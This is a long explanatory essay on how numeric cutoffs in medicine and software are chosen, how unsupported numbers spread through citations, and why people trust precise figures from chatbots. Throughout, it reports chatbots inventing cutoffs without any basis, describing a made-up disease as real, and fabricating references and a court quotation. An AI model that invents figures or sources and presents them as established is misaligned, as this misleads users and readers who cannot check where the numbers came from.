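Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein that the prostate releases into the blood, often in larger amounts when a man has cancer. The cutoff of 4.0 ng/mL began as the upper end of the range an early commercial assay found in healthy men. A weakness of this method, which WHO also noted in its report on diabetes, is that it labels a fixed share of healthy people abnormal regardless of how common the disease is. William Catalona and colleagues used 4.0 in a 1991 screening study and found cancer in 22% of men with levels from 4.0 to 9.9. In 1994 American regulators approved the test for detecting cancer.

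For years nobody could tell how many cancers the cutoff missed, because doctors rarely biopsied men whose PSA was below it. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial offered biopsies to all its participants. In 2004 Ian Thompson and colleagues reported on 2,950 men in its placebo group whose PSA had never exceeded 4.0 in seven years. Biopsies found cancer in 449 (15.2%), and 67 of these cancers were high-grade, the more dangerous kind. The overall cancer rate rose with PSA, from 6.6% at 0.5 or less to 26.9% at 3.1 to 4.0, and no level was free of risk.

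A year later the same team used the trial to estimate how the test performs at several cutoffs:

| PSA cutoff (ng/mL) | Sensitivity for any prostate cancer | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 83% | 39% |
| 2.1 | 53% | 73% |
| 3.1 | 32% | 87% |
| 4.1 | 21% | 94% |

Lowering the PSA cutoff can do harm, because many prostate cancers grow so slowly that they never cause symptoms, while treatment can leave a man incontinent or impotent. Gilbert Welch and colleagues (2005) calculated that a cutoff of 2.5 would raise the number of American men aged 40 to 69 with an abnormal result from 1.5 million to 3.3 million, without evidence that the additional men would benefit. In 2009 the American Urological Association stopped recommending any single PSA value as the trigger for a biopsy.

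### Two cutoffs that began as guesses

In 1987 Britain's Royal College of Physicians advised men to drink no more than 21 units of alcohol (10 ml of pure alcohol each) a week and women no more than 14. Two other medical colleges gave the same limits, and the government adopted them. Twenty years later Richard Smith, a former editor of the *British Medical Journal* who had served on the college's working party, told *The Times* that the figures had been "plucked out of the air" and were a sort of intelligent guess.

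Defenders of the limits say they did have a scientific basis. Researchers had already linked drinking to mortality. In 1981, for example, Michael Marmot and colleagues reported that male civil servants who drank moderately died at lower rates than both abstainers and heavier drinkers. Both accounts can be largely true, because the working party knew that heavy drinking was dangerous and roughly where the danger became serious, but no study available to it could have justified choosing 21 units over 18 or 25.

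The replacement shows how to derive such a limit openly. In 2016 the chief medical officers of the United Kingdom set 14 units a week for both sexes, after researchers in Sheffield had modeled how much drinking gives a person about a 1% lifetime risk of dying from alcohol. The choice of 1% is a value judgment, and the report states it, which allowed critics to attack it as too strict.

The other guess is the cutoff for major depression. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual requires at least five of nine symptoms, lasting two weeks and including low mood or loss of interest. Robert Spitzer, who led the manual's 1980 revision, told the psychiatrist Daniel Carlat in an interview that five was an arbitrary number. The group had asked clinicians and researchers how many symptoms a diagnosis should require, and four seemed too few and six too many. Research criteria from 1972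 had already required five of eight symptoms, but those also came from clinical judgment.

Kenneth Kendler and Charles Gardner (1998) tested the five-symptom cutoff for depression on pairs of twins. If five symptoms marked the start of a distinct illness, people with five should have had a clearly worse outlook than people with four, and so should their twins. Instead, the risk of later depression rose steadily with the number of symptoms, with no break at five. Psychiatrists still use the cutoff. It helps clinicians and researchers by giving them a common definition, though a cutoff of four or six would do this equally well.

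### What goes wrong when data choose the cutoff

A cutoff derived from data is not automatically better than one set by a committee's judgment. One common fault is to split a continuous measurement in two before analyzing it. *Prevalence and Cost Implications of Changing Definitions for CHD Risk Factors* (Kaplan and Ganiats, 2004) starts from the premise that most conditions form a spectrum, although doctors treat a diagnosis as present or absent. With a cutoff of 126, a glucose level of 127 is grouped with 300 rather than with 125.

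Patrick Royston, Douglas Altman and Willi Sauerbrei (2006) explain why this is a bad idea in statistical analysis. It throws away information, hides the shape of the relationship and leaves part of a risk factor's effect unaccounted for. The loss is easy to calculate in a simple case. If a measurement follows a bell curve and the outcome rises weakly in a straight line with it, the share of the information that survives a split is roughly

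(height of the bell curve at the cutoff)² / (q × (1 − q))

where q is the share of people above the cutoff and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. A split at the median keeps 64%, so the researchers might as well have discarded a third of their patients. A split that separates the top 10% keeps only 34%. A decision about treatment needs a cutoff, but the analysis that comes before it does not.

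Another fault is to try every cutoff on a sample and report the one that looks best. Mariska Leeflang and colleagues (2008) showed by simulation that this exaggerates sensitivity and specificity, particularly in small studies. Part of the chosen cutoff's apparent accuracy is luck, because it happens to suit the patients in that sample.

A useless test makes the size of the problem clear. Suppose scores have the same distribution in ill and healthy people, so that the true Youden index is zero at every cutoff. With n ill and n healthy people and no tied scores, the best cutoff in the sample will have an average apparent Youden index of

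(4ⁿ / C(2n, n) − 1) / 2n

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n people from 2n. For 20 people in each group this comes to 0.17, as if the test had a sensitivity and specificity of about 59% each. For 200 in each group it is still 0.06. Researchers can avoid the error by fixing the cutoff in advance or testing it on new patients.

The cutoff can also depend on the method used to choose it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2016), in *The Association of Retinopathy and Plasma Glucose and HbA1c*, studied 3,124 people in a district of Beijing. Retinopathy increased sharply in the tenth of participants with the highest fasting glucose, those above 7.03 mmol/L. The ROC curve for the same people gave a best cutoff of 6.52 mmol/L. A researcher could honestly report either figure as the result of the data.

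Selective reporting carries the distortion into summaries of many studies. Brooke Levis and colleagues (2017) examined research on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27 with a standard cutoff of 10. Using the original patient data from 13 studies, they compared the published results with the results for every cutoff. Eleven of the studies had published results for a cutoff of 10, but only three to six had published them for any other relevant cutoff. Researchers tended to report lower cutoffs when the questionnaire missed many cases and higher ones when it caught most cases.

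In the combined published figures, sensitivity rose with the cutoff over part of the range, which is impossible. The published and complete data agreed at a cutoff of 10, but their sensitivity estimates differed by 5 to 15 percentage points at other cutoffs. Someone who averages published cutoffs, or a model trained on the papers that report them, inherits this error even if every paper is accurate.

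### Whether a model does anything worse

This history supplies a defense for the chatbot that told a programmer to merge help articles above 0.85. Set out step by step, it runs as follows:

1. Risk usually rises gradually, so nothing in nature marks the cutoff.
2. Anyone who states a cutoff has therefore chosen it, not discovered it.
3. Expert committees have made that choice on thin grounds, and sometimes by guessing.
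4. A cutoff performs the same no matter who chose it.
5. A model that makes one up therefore does nothing worse than a committee.

Risk usually rises gradually, without a natural break, though fasting glucose is a partial exception. Some cutoffs are still better than others, because the cost-based rule can identify a best one without such a break. Setting the 2016 British alcohol limit required choosing an acceptable level of risk, and the evidence then roughly determined the number.

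The claim that cutoffs rest on thin grounds fits the symptom count for depression well but fits blood pressure badly, since large trials had shown that treatment helped people whose readings were well below the older cutoffs. A cutoff performs the same whoever chose it, but users deciding whether to rely on a number usually can't observe how it performs, though they can examine where it came from.

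The argument is stronger without the claim that all cutoffs are equal. A language model has learned from many papers in which practitioners chose cutoffs, so its number may be an informed guess, like the one Smith described. No committee will set a cutoff for when two help articles are duplicates, and a programmer might guess worse than the model. People also need some number to act on. When Wong and colleagues cast doubt on the glucose cutoff, two doctors quoted by Medical News Today asked what they would tell patients who wanted to know if they had diabetes. They concluded that it was probably best to keep the existing cutoff until a better tool arrived.

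That version justifies giving the programmer a starting value, but not calling that value standard or safe. The history of medical cutoffs suggests why the difference matters.

The clearest reason is that a number with a known origin can be checked. The grounds for the 1997 glucose cutoff are on record, so readers can see that the three retinopathy studies pointed to about 6.0, and Wong and colleagues could check whether better photographs gave the same answer. Knowing the origin helps even when it is weak. Once Spitzer had explained how his group arrived at five symptoms, nobody had to look for a study that proved the number. The programmer who gets 0.85 without a source has nothing to check. The objection applies to any number without a known origin, whether it comes from a committee or a model. Spitzer's explanation came decades after the decision, and a model that searches the literature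 and cites what it finds can do better than his group did.

Accountability is a weaker reply, but it still has some force. Committee members sign their reports, and other experts can oppose them by name, as WHO did over prediabetes. Bad incentives remain. Among panels that changed the definitions of common diseases, most widened them, none reported a rigorous assessment of the possible harms, and most had a majority of members with financial ties to drug companies. But outsiders could count those ties because the members had disclosed them. The criticism also led to proposed rules for panels that move a cutoff, which Medical Xpress (2017) called the first serious attempt of its kind. *Widening Disease Definitions*, an article for family doctors, advises them to ask how many people a new definition will affect before they accept it. When a chatbot invents a cutoff, its developer is responsible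 for the product, but no one chose that number or can explain it.

Doctors could lower the cutoff from 140 to 126 because everyone knew the old cutoff and which document had set it. A cutoff invented by a language model may exist only in private conversations and in the software that people build from them. Another model, or the same one next month, may give a different value, and if a cutoff of 0.85 turns out to delete good articles, there is no published recommendation to withdraw. A developer can retrain a model much faster than a profession can agree on a guideline, and official cutoffs often remain in use after people begin to doubt them. But the developer must first learn that the number is wrong, and no one keeps a record of the cutoffs that models invent.

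A committee that presents a guess as a research finding has fabricated a threshold in the same sense as a chatbot that invents one, and the committee's number will probably reach far more people.

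## How an unsupported number spreads

A number gains authority when people repeat it without the doubts or limits that came with it. Suppose the programmer with the help articles writes in her tool's documentation, "We use 0.85, which seemed about right." A colleague copies the setting but leaves out "which seemed about right." Their company puts the value in its guidelines for cleaning data, and later authors cite the guidelines. Everyone involved may have acted in good faith, but the cutoff now has an official source even though nobody has tested it on any documents.

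Any citation in a chain can fail to support its claim. *MyCites* describes a check of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2% of the cited articles did not support the claim at all. If each citation failed independently at that rate, all five citations in a chain of five would hold up only 69% of the time.

### A belief built from citations

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped the citations behind a claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Many papers stated that patients' muscle fibers produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibers. Greenberg searched the English-language papers in PubMed, an index of medical literature, and found 242 that discussed the claim, with 675 citations about it.

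Four papers with experimental data supported the belief. All four came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the belief. Three of these came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibers in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibers. The four supportive papers still received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers' data. Two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive four, so citing authors seem to have avoided the findings rather than a rival group.

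Reviews and other papers without their own data did most of the spreading. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to another, and found that 95% of them ran through four reviews by one research group. From 1996 to 2007 the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Path counts exaggerate the spread because paths multiply at each step. If every paper cites two earlier ones, a single paper has 1,024 paths leading ten steps back. Counts of individual citations are easier to interpret. There were 636 supportive citations and 21 critical ones.

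Some authors also misreported the papers they cited. One study found no β amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and only a "few fibres" containing it in the other two, yet three later papers cited the study as confirmation. Another paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes", and a later one cited it while stating as fact that the deposits come first. Nine of the 37 citations for this claim about timing were to papers that did not discuss timing. Similarly, a cutoff that someone had only tried could later be cited as validated, without any new experiment.

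Greenberg tested whether neglecting critical papers mattered by simulating a network in which every author who supported the belief also acknowledged the contrary evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities too. The simulation can't show what readers believed or whether the belief is false. Greenberg also chose a belief from his own specialty, and a colleague checked the data extraction for only 17% of the papers. But he found the same distortions in research proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and applicants sometimes used these distortions to justify their requests.

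The pattern extends beyond one disease. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* applied the method to 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Their authors mostly cited one another, while an article that questioned the operation received two citations. According to *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications”*, researchers who tried to trace claims about how often physicians die by suicide could not identify a primary source. Every chain they followed ended in a claim without a citation, a document that did not contain the claim, or a document they couldn't open.

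### Five sentences about hospital patients

In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 39,946 hospital inpatients in their records, 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, about one for every 3,000 people treated. The letter did not describe how addiction had been identified, and it included no follow-up after patients went home.

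In 2017 Pamela Leung, David Juurlink and colleagues examined all 608 articles that had cited the letter. Eleven other letters that the journal published around the same time had a median of 11 citations. According to Inverse, 439 of the articles (72%) cited the letter as evidence that opioids were safe. The Washington Times (2017) reports that 491 (81%) did not mention that the patients were in hospital. One article quoted by CBS News described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction".

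Porter and Jick's figure was real, but it came from people on short hospital stays. Later authors applied it to people taking opioids at home for chronic pain, where it had no support. A chatbot makes the same mistake when it applies a real cutoff to a population in which the cutoff hasn't been tested.

WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* reports that the 2017 team believes these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' concerns about addiction. A count of citations can't establish that. Citations rose sharply after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995, so the drug's marketing may have drawn attention to the letter, as well as benefiting from it. An unsupported number evidently spreads faster when someone profits from it. Juurlink told CBS News that manufacturers had used the letter to convince front-line doctors, and in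 2007 the maker of OxyContin and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

The journal attached a warning to the letter 37 years after publishing it, a step that Becker, writing in the *BMJ*, calls unprecedented. Throughout that time, anyone with access to a medical library could have read the letter's five sentences and seen that they concerned hospital patients.

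### An invented disease

Chatbots can repeat an unsupported claim much sooner. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented "bixonimania", a discoloration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She and her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). She told Scientific American in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students how a language model could turn a loose mention of a condition into a full-blown disease. The lead author's name means "the Lying Loser", and the acknowledgments thank a professor at Starfleet Academy.

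*Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), the first preprint, gives figures a reader would expect in a real paper on diagnosis, including a prevalence of roughly 1 in 90,000 and a detection program with 92% accuracy, a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.90. The sentence after the accuracy figure states that "this entire paper is made up". The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a 15% rise in pigmentation among "made-up" participants and includes a photograph captioned "Stage 4 Bixonimania", which implies cutoffs between stages that the paper never defines.

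In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* reports that chatbots put its prevalence at 1 in 90,000, while *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that the search engine Perplexity told a user that 90,000 people worldwide had it. The two figures happen to agree, since one in 90,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people is 90,000. The number matches the one in the preprint, which suggests that the chatbots copied it rather than made it up.

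Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use as training text. But Common Crawl probably doesn't explain the earliest answers, which appeared within weeks of the first posts, because developers usually take months to train and release a model. Copilot and Perplexity search the web while they answer, so they could have found the posts directly. The experiment therefore shows how fast planted text can reach users, but not that a model learned about the disease in training.

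The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. Its discussion section calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, cites a reference, and adds that further research is underway. The journal retracted the paper 16 months later, after a *Nature* reporter asked about it. According to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, the retraction notice mentioned a reference to "a fictitious disease".

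Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made chatbots treat the disease as more credible, but gives no measurements. The chatbots were slow to stop describing it as real. Tangermann writes that in early 2026 ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was probably made up, and a few days later that it was real.

### References that do not exist

People invented bixonimania and its figures, but models also invent support for claims, and some of it ends up in print. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections, three of preprints and one of journal articles. They looked up each title in scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. A missing title doesn't prove fabrication, because databases have gaps and software misreads references. The researchers therefore took the share of unmatched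 titles before chatbots became common as the normal error rate, and counted only the excess:

hallucinated references ≈ (unmatched share now − unmatched share before) × number of references

By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, to 1.91% on SSRN, which specializes in social science and law. The excess came to about 12,700 references in one month. Projecting the trend to the end of the year gave 146,932 for 2025.

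The estimate looks like an exact count, but it includes four months for which Zhao and colleagues had no data. Nearly two-thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, the collection of journal articles, where they checked a random tenth of recent papers and evidently scaled up the result. "About 150,000" would have been just as informative. Unlike an invented number, though, theirs comes with a description of the method, so a reader can discover the false precision.

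The main finding doesn't depend on the exact figures. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more hallucinated references, and another audit, by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, found a similar rise. Nonexistent references appeared in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023 and one of every 277 from early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Chatbots may not be the only cause. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* also mentions paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers, and changes in which journals the databases cover. It reports that review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other papers, which is worrying because most citation paths in Greenberg's network ran through reviews.

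Peer review catches few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. A quick check can also mislead an editor. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes suspected fabrications with plausible titles and identifiers that lead to real but unrelated papers. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

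None of these audits recorded which claim each false reference was cited for, so nobody knows how many were cited for a number. A false reference makes an unsupported cutoff look as if someone had derived it.

Fabricated support has reached government documents as well. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review of a computer system that penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department was paying the consulting firm Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars for the work. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to repay part of the fee.

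The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, since consultants can examine a computer system without using academic literature. But Rudge told *The Guardian* that the corrected version often replaced one fake reference with several new ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not come from any particular source. The known fabrications were references and a quotation, not figures or cutoffs.

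### Public numbers and private ones

No one seems to have documented a case in which a model invented a figure or cutoff and a later text cited it as fact. The retracted paper on dark circles comes closest, but people rather than a model invented the disease, the paper repeated none of the false figures, and nobody has established whether its authors found the preprint through a chatbot.

A lack of proven cases is weak evidence that made-up numbers don't spread from chatbots into later texts. To prove a case, an investigator would need the original conversation, a search showing that no earlier source had the number, and the later text that relied on it. Users rarely publish their conversations, and someone who takes a cutoff from a chatbot may not mention it.

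Critics could check the opioid letter and the official medical cutoffs because both were public, although the journal still took 37 years to publish its warning about the letter. They can't check a number from a private chat in the same way unless the user keeps the answer.

How a private number spreads also depends on whether other users get the same one. If a model gives a different cutoff each time, no single value can become widely trusted. But some tuned models put nearly all their probability on one number when asked for a random integer. If they do the same with cutoffs, hundreds of people could separately get 0.85 from one model and put it in their code and blog posts. A later reader would mistake this for independent agreement. Greenberg could trace his four authoritative papers to one laboratory because they named it, but the blog posts might contain nothing that links them to the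 same model.

### Whether invented numbers return through training

Zhao and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which future models learn today's hallucinations, because developers often train on the same open collections of papers. There is good evidence for parts of this loop. In their audit, they found that hallucinated references enter the literature in large numbers, and that Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that other papers cite but nobody can link to a real publication. Someone who looks up such a reference may therefore find an entry for it.

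They did not measure whether models later learn these references. For this step they cite a 2024 study by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, which examined a different problem from learning a particular false statement. Shumailov's team trained successive models on the output of earlier ones and found that the later models lost rare content and deteriorated.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy," which doesn't name a real technique, is better evidence that models can learn a published error. Aaron Snoswell and colleagues reported in 2025 that the phrase probably arose when software digitized papers from the 1950s and joined words from neighboring columns, and that a mistranslation from Persian later spread it. When they gave models passages from those papers to complete, GPT-3 and some later models produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 did not. They concluded that the newer models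 had most likely learned it from Common Crawl. Because the phrase began with scanning and translation, the case covers only the part of the loop from published text to model.

Pretrained models are unreliable on facts that appear only once in their training text, so a baseless cutoff in a single blog post would probably have little effect. A model learns a value much more easily when hundreds of pages repeat it, but has no direct way to determine whether those pages had independent grounds for it.

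Unsupported numbers can also spread more directly through web search, without a model being trained on them. If a user publishes a cutoff that a chatbot invented, another chatbot can find the page and cite it as a source. Chatbots appear to have picked up the prevalence of bixonimania this way within weeks, but nobody has yet documented the same thing happening with a number that a model invented.

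## Why people believe precise numbers from a model

The programmer with the help articles could not see where 0.85 came from, so she had to judge it by its form and by her general opinion of chatbots. No study appears to have tested whether people use an invented cutoff from a chatbot. Most of the explanation for why people trust such cutoffs is inferred from experiments on how they react to exact figures and to wrong answers from AI systems.

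### Exactness as a sign of knowledge

The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments on exact answers that Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer published in 2014. In one, volunteers saw answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, and rated people who gave answers like "20.85 miles" as more confident than people who gave answers like "21 miles". In the other, participants guessed the prices of goods with the help of suggestions from an audience, some round ($60) and some exact ($63). According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, the 163 participants preferred audience members who had given exact figures when choosing advisers for later rounds.

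Preferring exact answers is reasonable if speakers are more likely to give them when they know the answer. Suppose people give an exact figure 80% of the time when they know the answer and 20% of the time when they are guessing. Hearing an exact figure then makes the odds that the speaker knows four times as high, a likelihood ratio of 4. If a speaker is equally likely to give an exact figure in either case, the ratio is 1 and the listener learns nothing from the exactness.

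*Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence* (Welsh, Navarro and Begg, 2011) measured how closely the exactness of people's answers matched their accuracy. Forty people read 40 facts, each containing a four-digit number, and then tried to recall 20 of the numbers. None of the true numbers ended in zero, but about half of the answers did, which suggests that people were rounding. For 29 of the 40 participants, more exact answers tended to be more accurate, but the average correlation was only 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match, so exactness was a weak sign of knowledge.

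Seven participants never rounded. Their average error was 23.3%, compared with 12.6% for everyone else, and they were slightly less confident. Welsh and his co-authors concluded that these people added meaningless final digits when they were unsure. The group was small, but an earlier pilot had found similar people. Anyone who trusted the exact digits in their advice would have been worse off.

A chatbot that invents cutoffs is like these seven people. Most speakers have a reason to round, because an exact figure is easier to prove wrong and a colleague who is often wrong loses credibility. There is no such penalty in the conversation when a chatbot gives a specific value, and most of the benchmarks that developers use don't penalize wrong answers. The more often a model gives exact figures without a basis, the less a user can rely on any one of them. Rates of other kinds of fabrication vary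 enormously between models, and users rarely know any of these rates.

### Exact figures from machines

*The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013) explains the effect of exactness using the philosopher Paul Grice's unspoken rules of conversation. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker gives them as much detail as they need and no more, so they treat extra detail as meaningful. That assumption should not apply to a machine that isn't trying to communicate anything, so people may read an exact number differently when it comes from a machine.

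Zhang and Schwarz asked 112 people to estimate what retailers pay for a DVD drive, given its retail price. When the price came from a retailer, people guessed $8.20 below a price of $30 but only $4.70 below a price of $29.75. When a computer program had supposedly averaged the prices at three shops, they guessed $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the exact one, which was not a significant difference. Zhang and Schwarz attribute the lack of a significant effect to the fact that a program doesn't intend to communicate anything. A simpler explanation is that averages usually come out with odd cents, so the participants had good reason to ignore the cents.

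Exactness also had no clear effect when it was irrelevant to the question. In another of their experiments, people learned that the basketball player ranked fifth for shooting accuracy made either 50.2% or 50% of his shots. The exact figure raised estimates for the player ranked eighth from 41.0% to 47.3% but made no significant difference to estimates for the player ranked 108th.

By contrast, Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021), in *When do you trust AI?*, found in five marketing studies that people rated information from an AI system more highly, and were more willing to act on it, when its numbers were precise. In three of the studies, a statistical analysis indicated that trust accounted for the effect. The size of the effect depended on how accurate the AI's information was and how good the products it recommended were.

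Zhang and Schwarz measured how far people's estimates moved from a given number, while Kim, Giroux and Lee measured what people thought of a recommendation and whether they would follow it. Both papers came out before ChatGPT. A chatbot writes in sentences and seems to choose its figure for the person who asked, so it may be more like the retailer than the price calculator. If so, the conversational explanation predicts that its exact figures will influence people more than round ones, but this is untested.

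Extra decimal places can make a medical risk estimate slightly less believable. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, sent 3,422 Americans to a mock website that supposedly calculated their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. The site gave each person a randomly chosen figure of about 2%, with up to three decimal places. People found whole numbers the most believable, by a small margin. When they saw two estimates with different numbers of decimals, large majorities considered them equally believable.

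### Experts and excessive precision

Professionals can react badly to too much precision. In *The too-much precision effect*, Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016) showed a house listing to 223 German real-estate agents, with an average of 17 years' experience, and to 230 amateurs from other occupations. Some participants saw a round asking price of €980,000, and others saw similar prices as exact as €978,781.63. The most that the amateurs would pay rose by about €30,000 with each extra digit. The agents' maximum rose at first and then fell, and the fitted curve peaks at about five digits, as in €978,790.

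The agents thought that a seller who named a very exact price was less competent. Across five experiments, which also covered jewelry, cars and job negotiations, this reaction disappeared when the seller gave a convincing reason for the exact price. This matters for chatbots because they readily give reasons. A statistician who would distrust an unexplained cutoff of 0.8473 might accept it after reading how somebody had validated it, even if the chatbot had invented that explanation too.

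Schultze and Loschelder (2020), in *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, tested 195 people and found that more precise advice had more influence. The effect was not strong, but it did not reverse at high precision. How people respond to confidence may also depend on how they think. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who score low on a test of reflective thinking take a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who score high tend to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seems to justify certainty.

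All these experiments on precision compare one number with another. When someone asks for a cutoff that does not exist, the more important comparison is between a number and an explanation that nobody has validated a cutoff. By the experiments' standards, 0.85 is not especially exact, so if it persuades the programmer, that is more likely because it is a usable answer than because it is precise.

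### Few people turn down an answer

Much better evidence shows that people take an answer when an AI system offers one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had access to advice from a language model. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong, so relying on it was not a sensible shortcut.

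In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people with access to it. In a repeat with prerecorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining.

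| How people got the advice | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, with payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically, with payment reminders | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
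| Automatically, with payment reminders | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

(Only participants with money at stake saw the reminders.)

When no money was at stake, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have missed questions they would have gotten right without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rating rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

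Payment helped only a little. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment where people asked for advice and saw reminders, participants with AI would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without it. Payment led people to ask for advice less often, so they could resist it to some extent.

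These effects would probably differ in size for cutoffs, because the questions were about films, not numbers, and the advice was almost always wrong. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when an assistant is usually right, as a good chatbot is on many subjects. But participants might have remembered the answer to a film question, while the programmer had probably never seen a correct cutoff for her articles and so had even less to check the chatbot's number against.

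*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a study of ways to reduce reliance on language models, comes closer to the programmer's situation because some of its tasks involved numbers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) had participants estimate a quantity, showed them one of five randomly chosen levels of advice from a language model, and let them revise their estimate. The usual measure of influence in such experiments is

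weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it completely. Reliance on the advice did not increase significantly with how often people used language models.

People typically move an estimate only about a third of the way toward another person's advice, according to earlier research that Marcoccia and her co-authors cite. This limits the effect of bad advice on people who already have an estimate. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cutoff often doesn't have one, so they have nothing to weigh the chatbot's number against.

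### Explanations and citations

Chatbots usually surround a number with reasons and references, which also affect trust. A 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that users overestimate a language model's accuracy when they see its default explanations (reported in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026).

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of explanations and sources. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an imaginary model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, people agreed with it 78% of the time. Adding an explanation raised this to 83%, while adding links to sources lowered it to 68%. With both, agreement was 77%, so the explanation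 canceled most of the benefit of the sources.

Conditions were favorable for sources because the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't.

People were also more careful when an explanation contradicted itself. They agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time in that case, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. In one example, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. A model that invents a cutoff may give no second number that contradicts it, so users may not get this warning.

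Palod and colleagues tested explanations on problems that participants could not easily solve. They showed high school graduates eight questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from an AI that was right on half of them. They conclude that explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures support a weaker claim. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 61% to 75%, and of wrong ones only from about 53% to 58%. With 25 people in each group, the increase for wrong answers could easily be chance. When the explanation also argued against the answer, people accepted 68% of the correct answers and about 47% of the wrong ones. A chatbot that gives a cutoff could also give the case against it.

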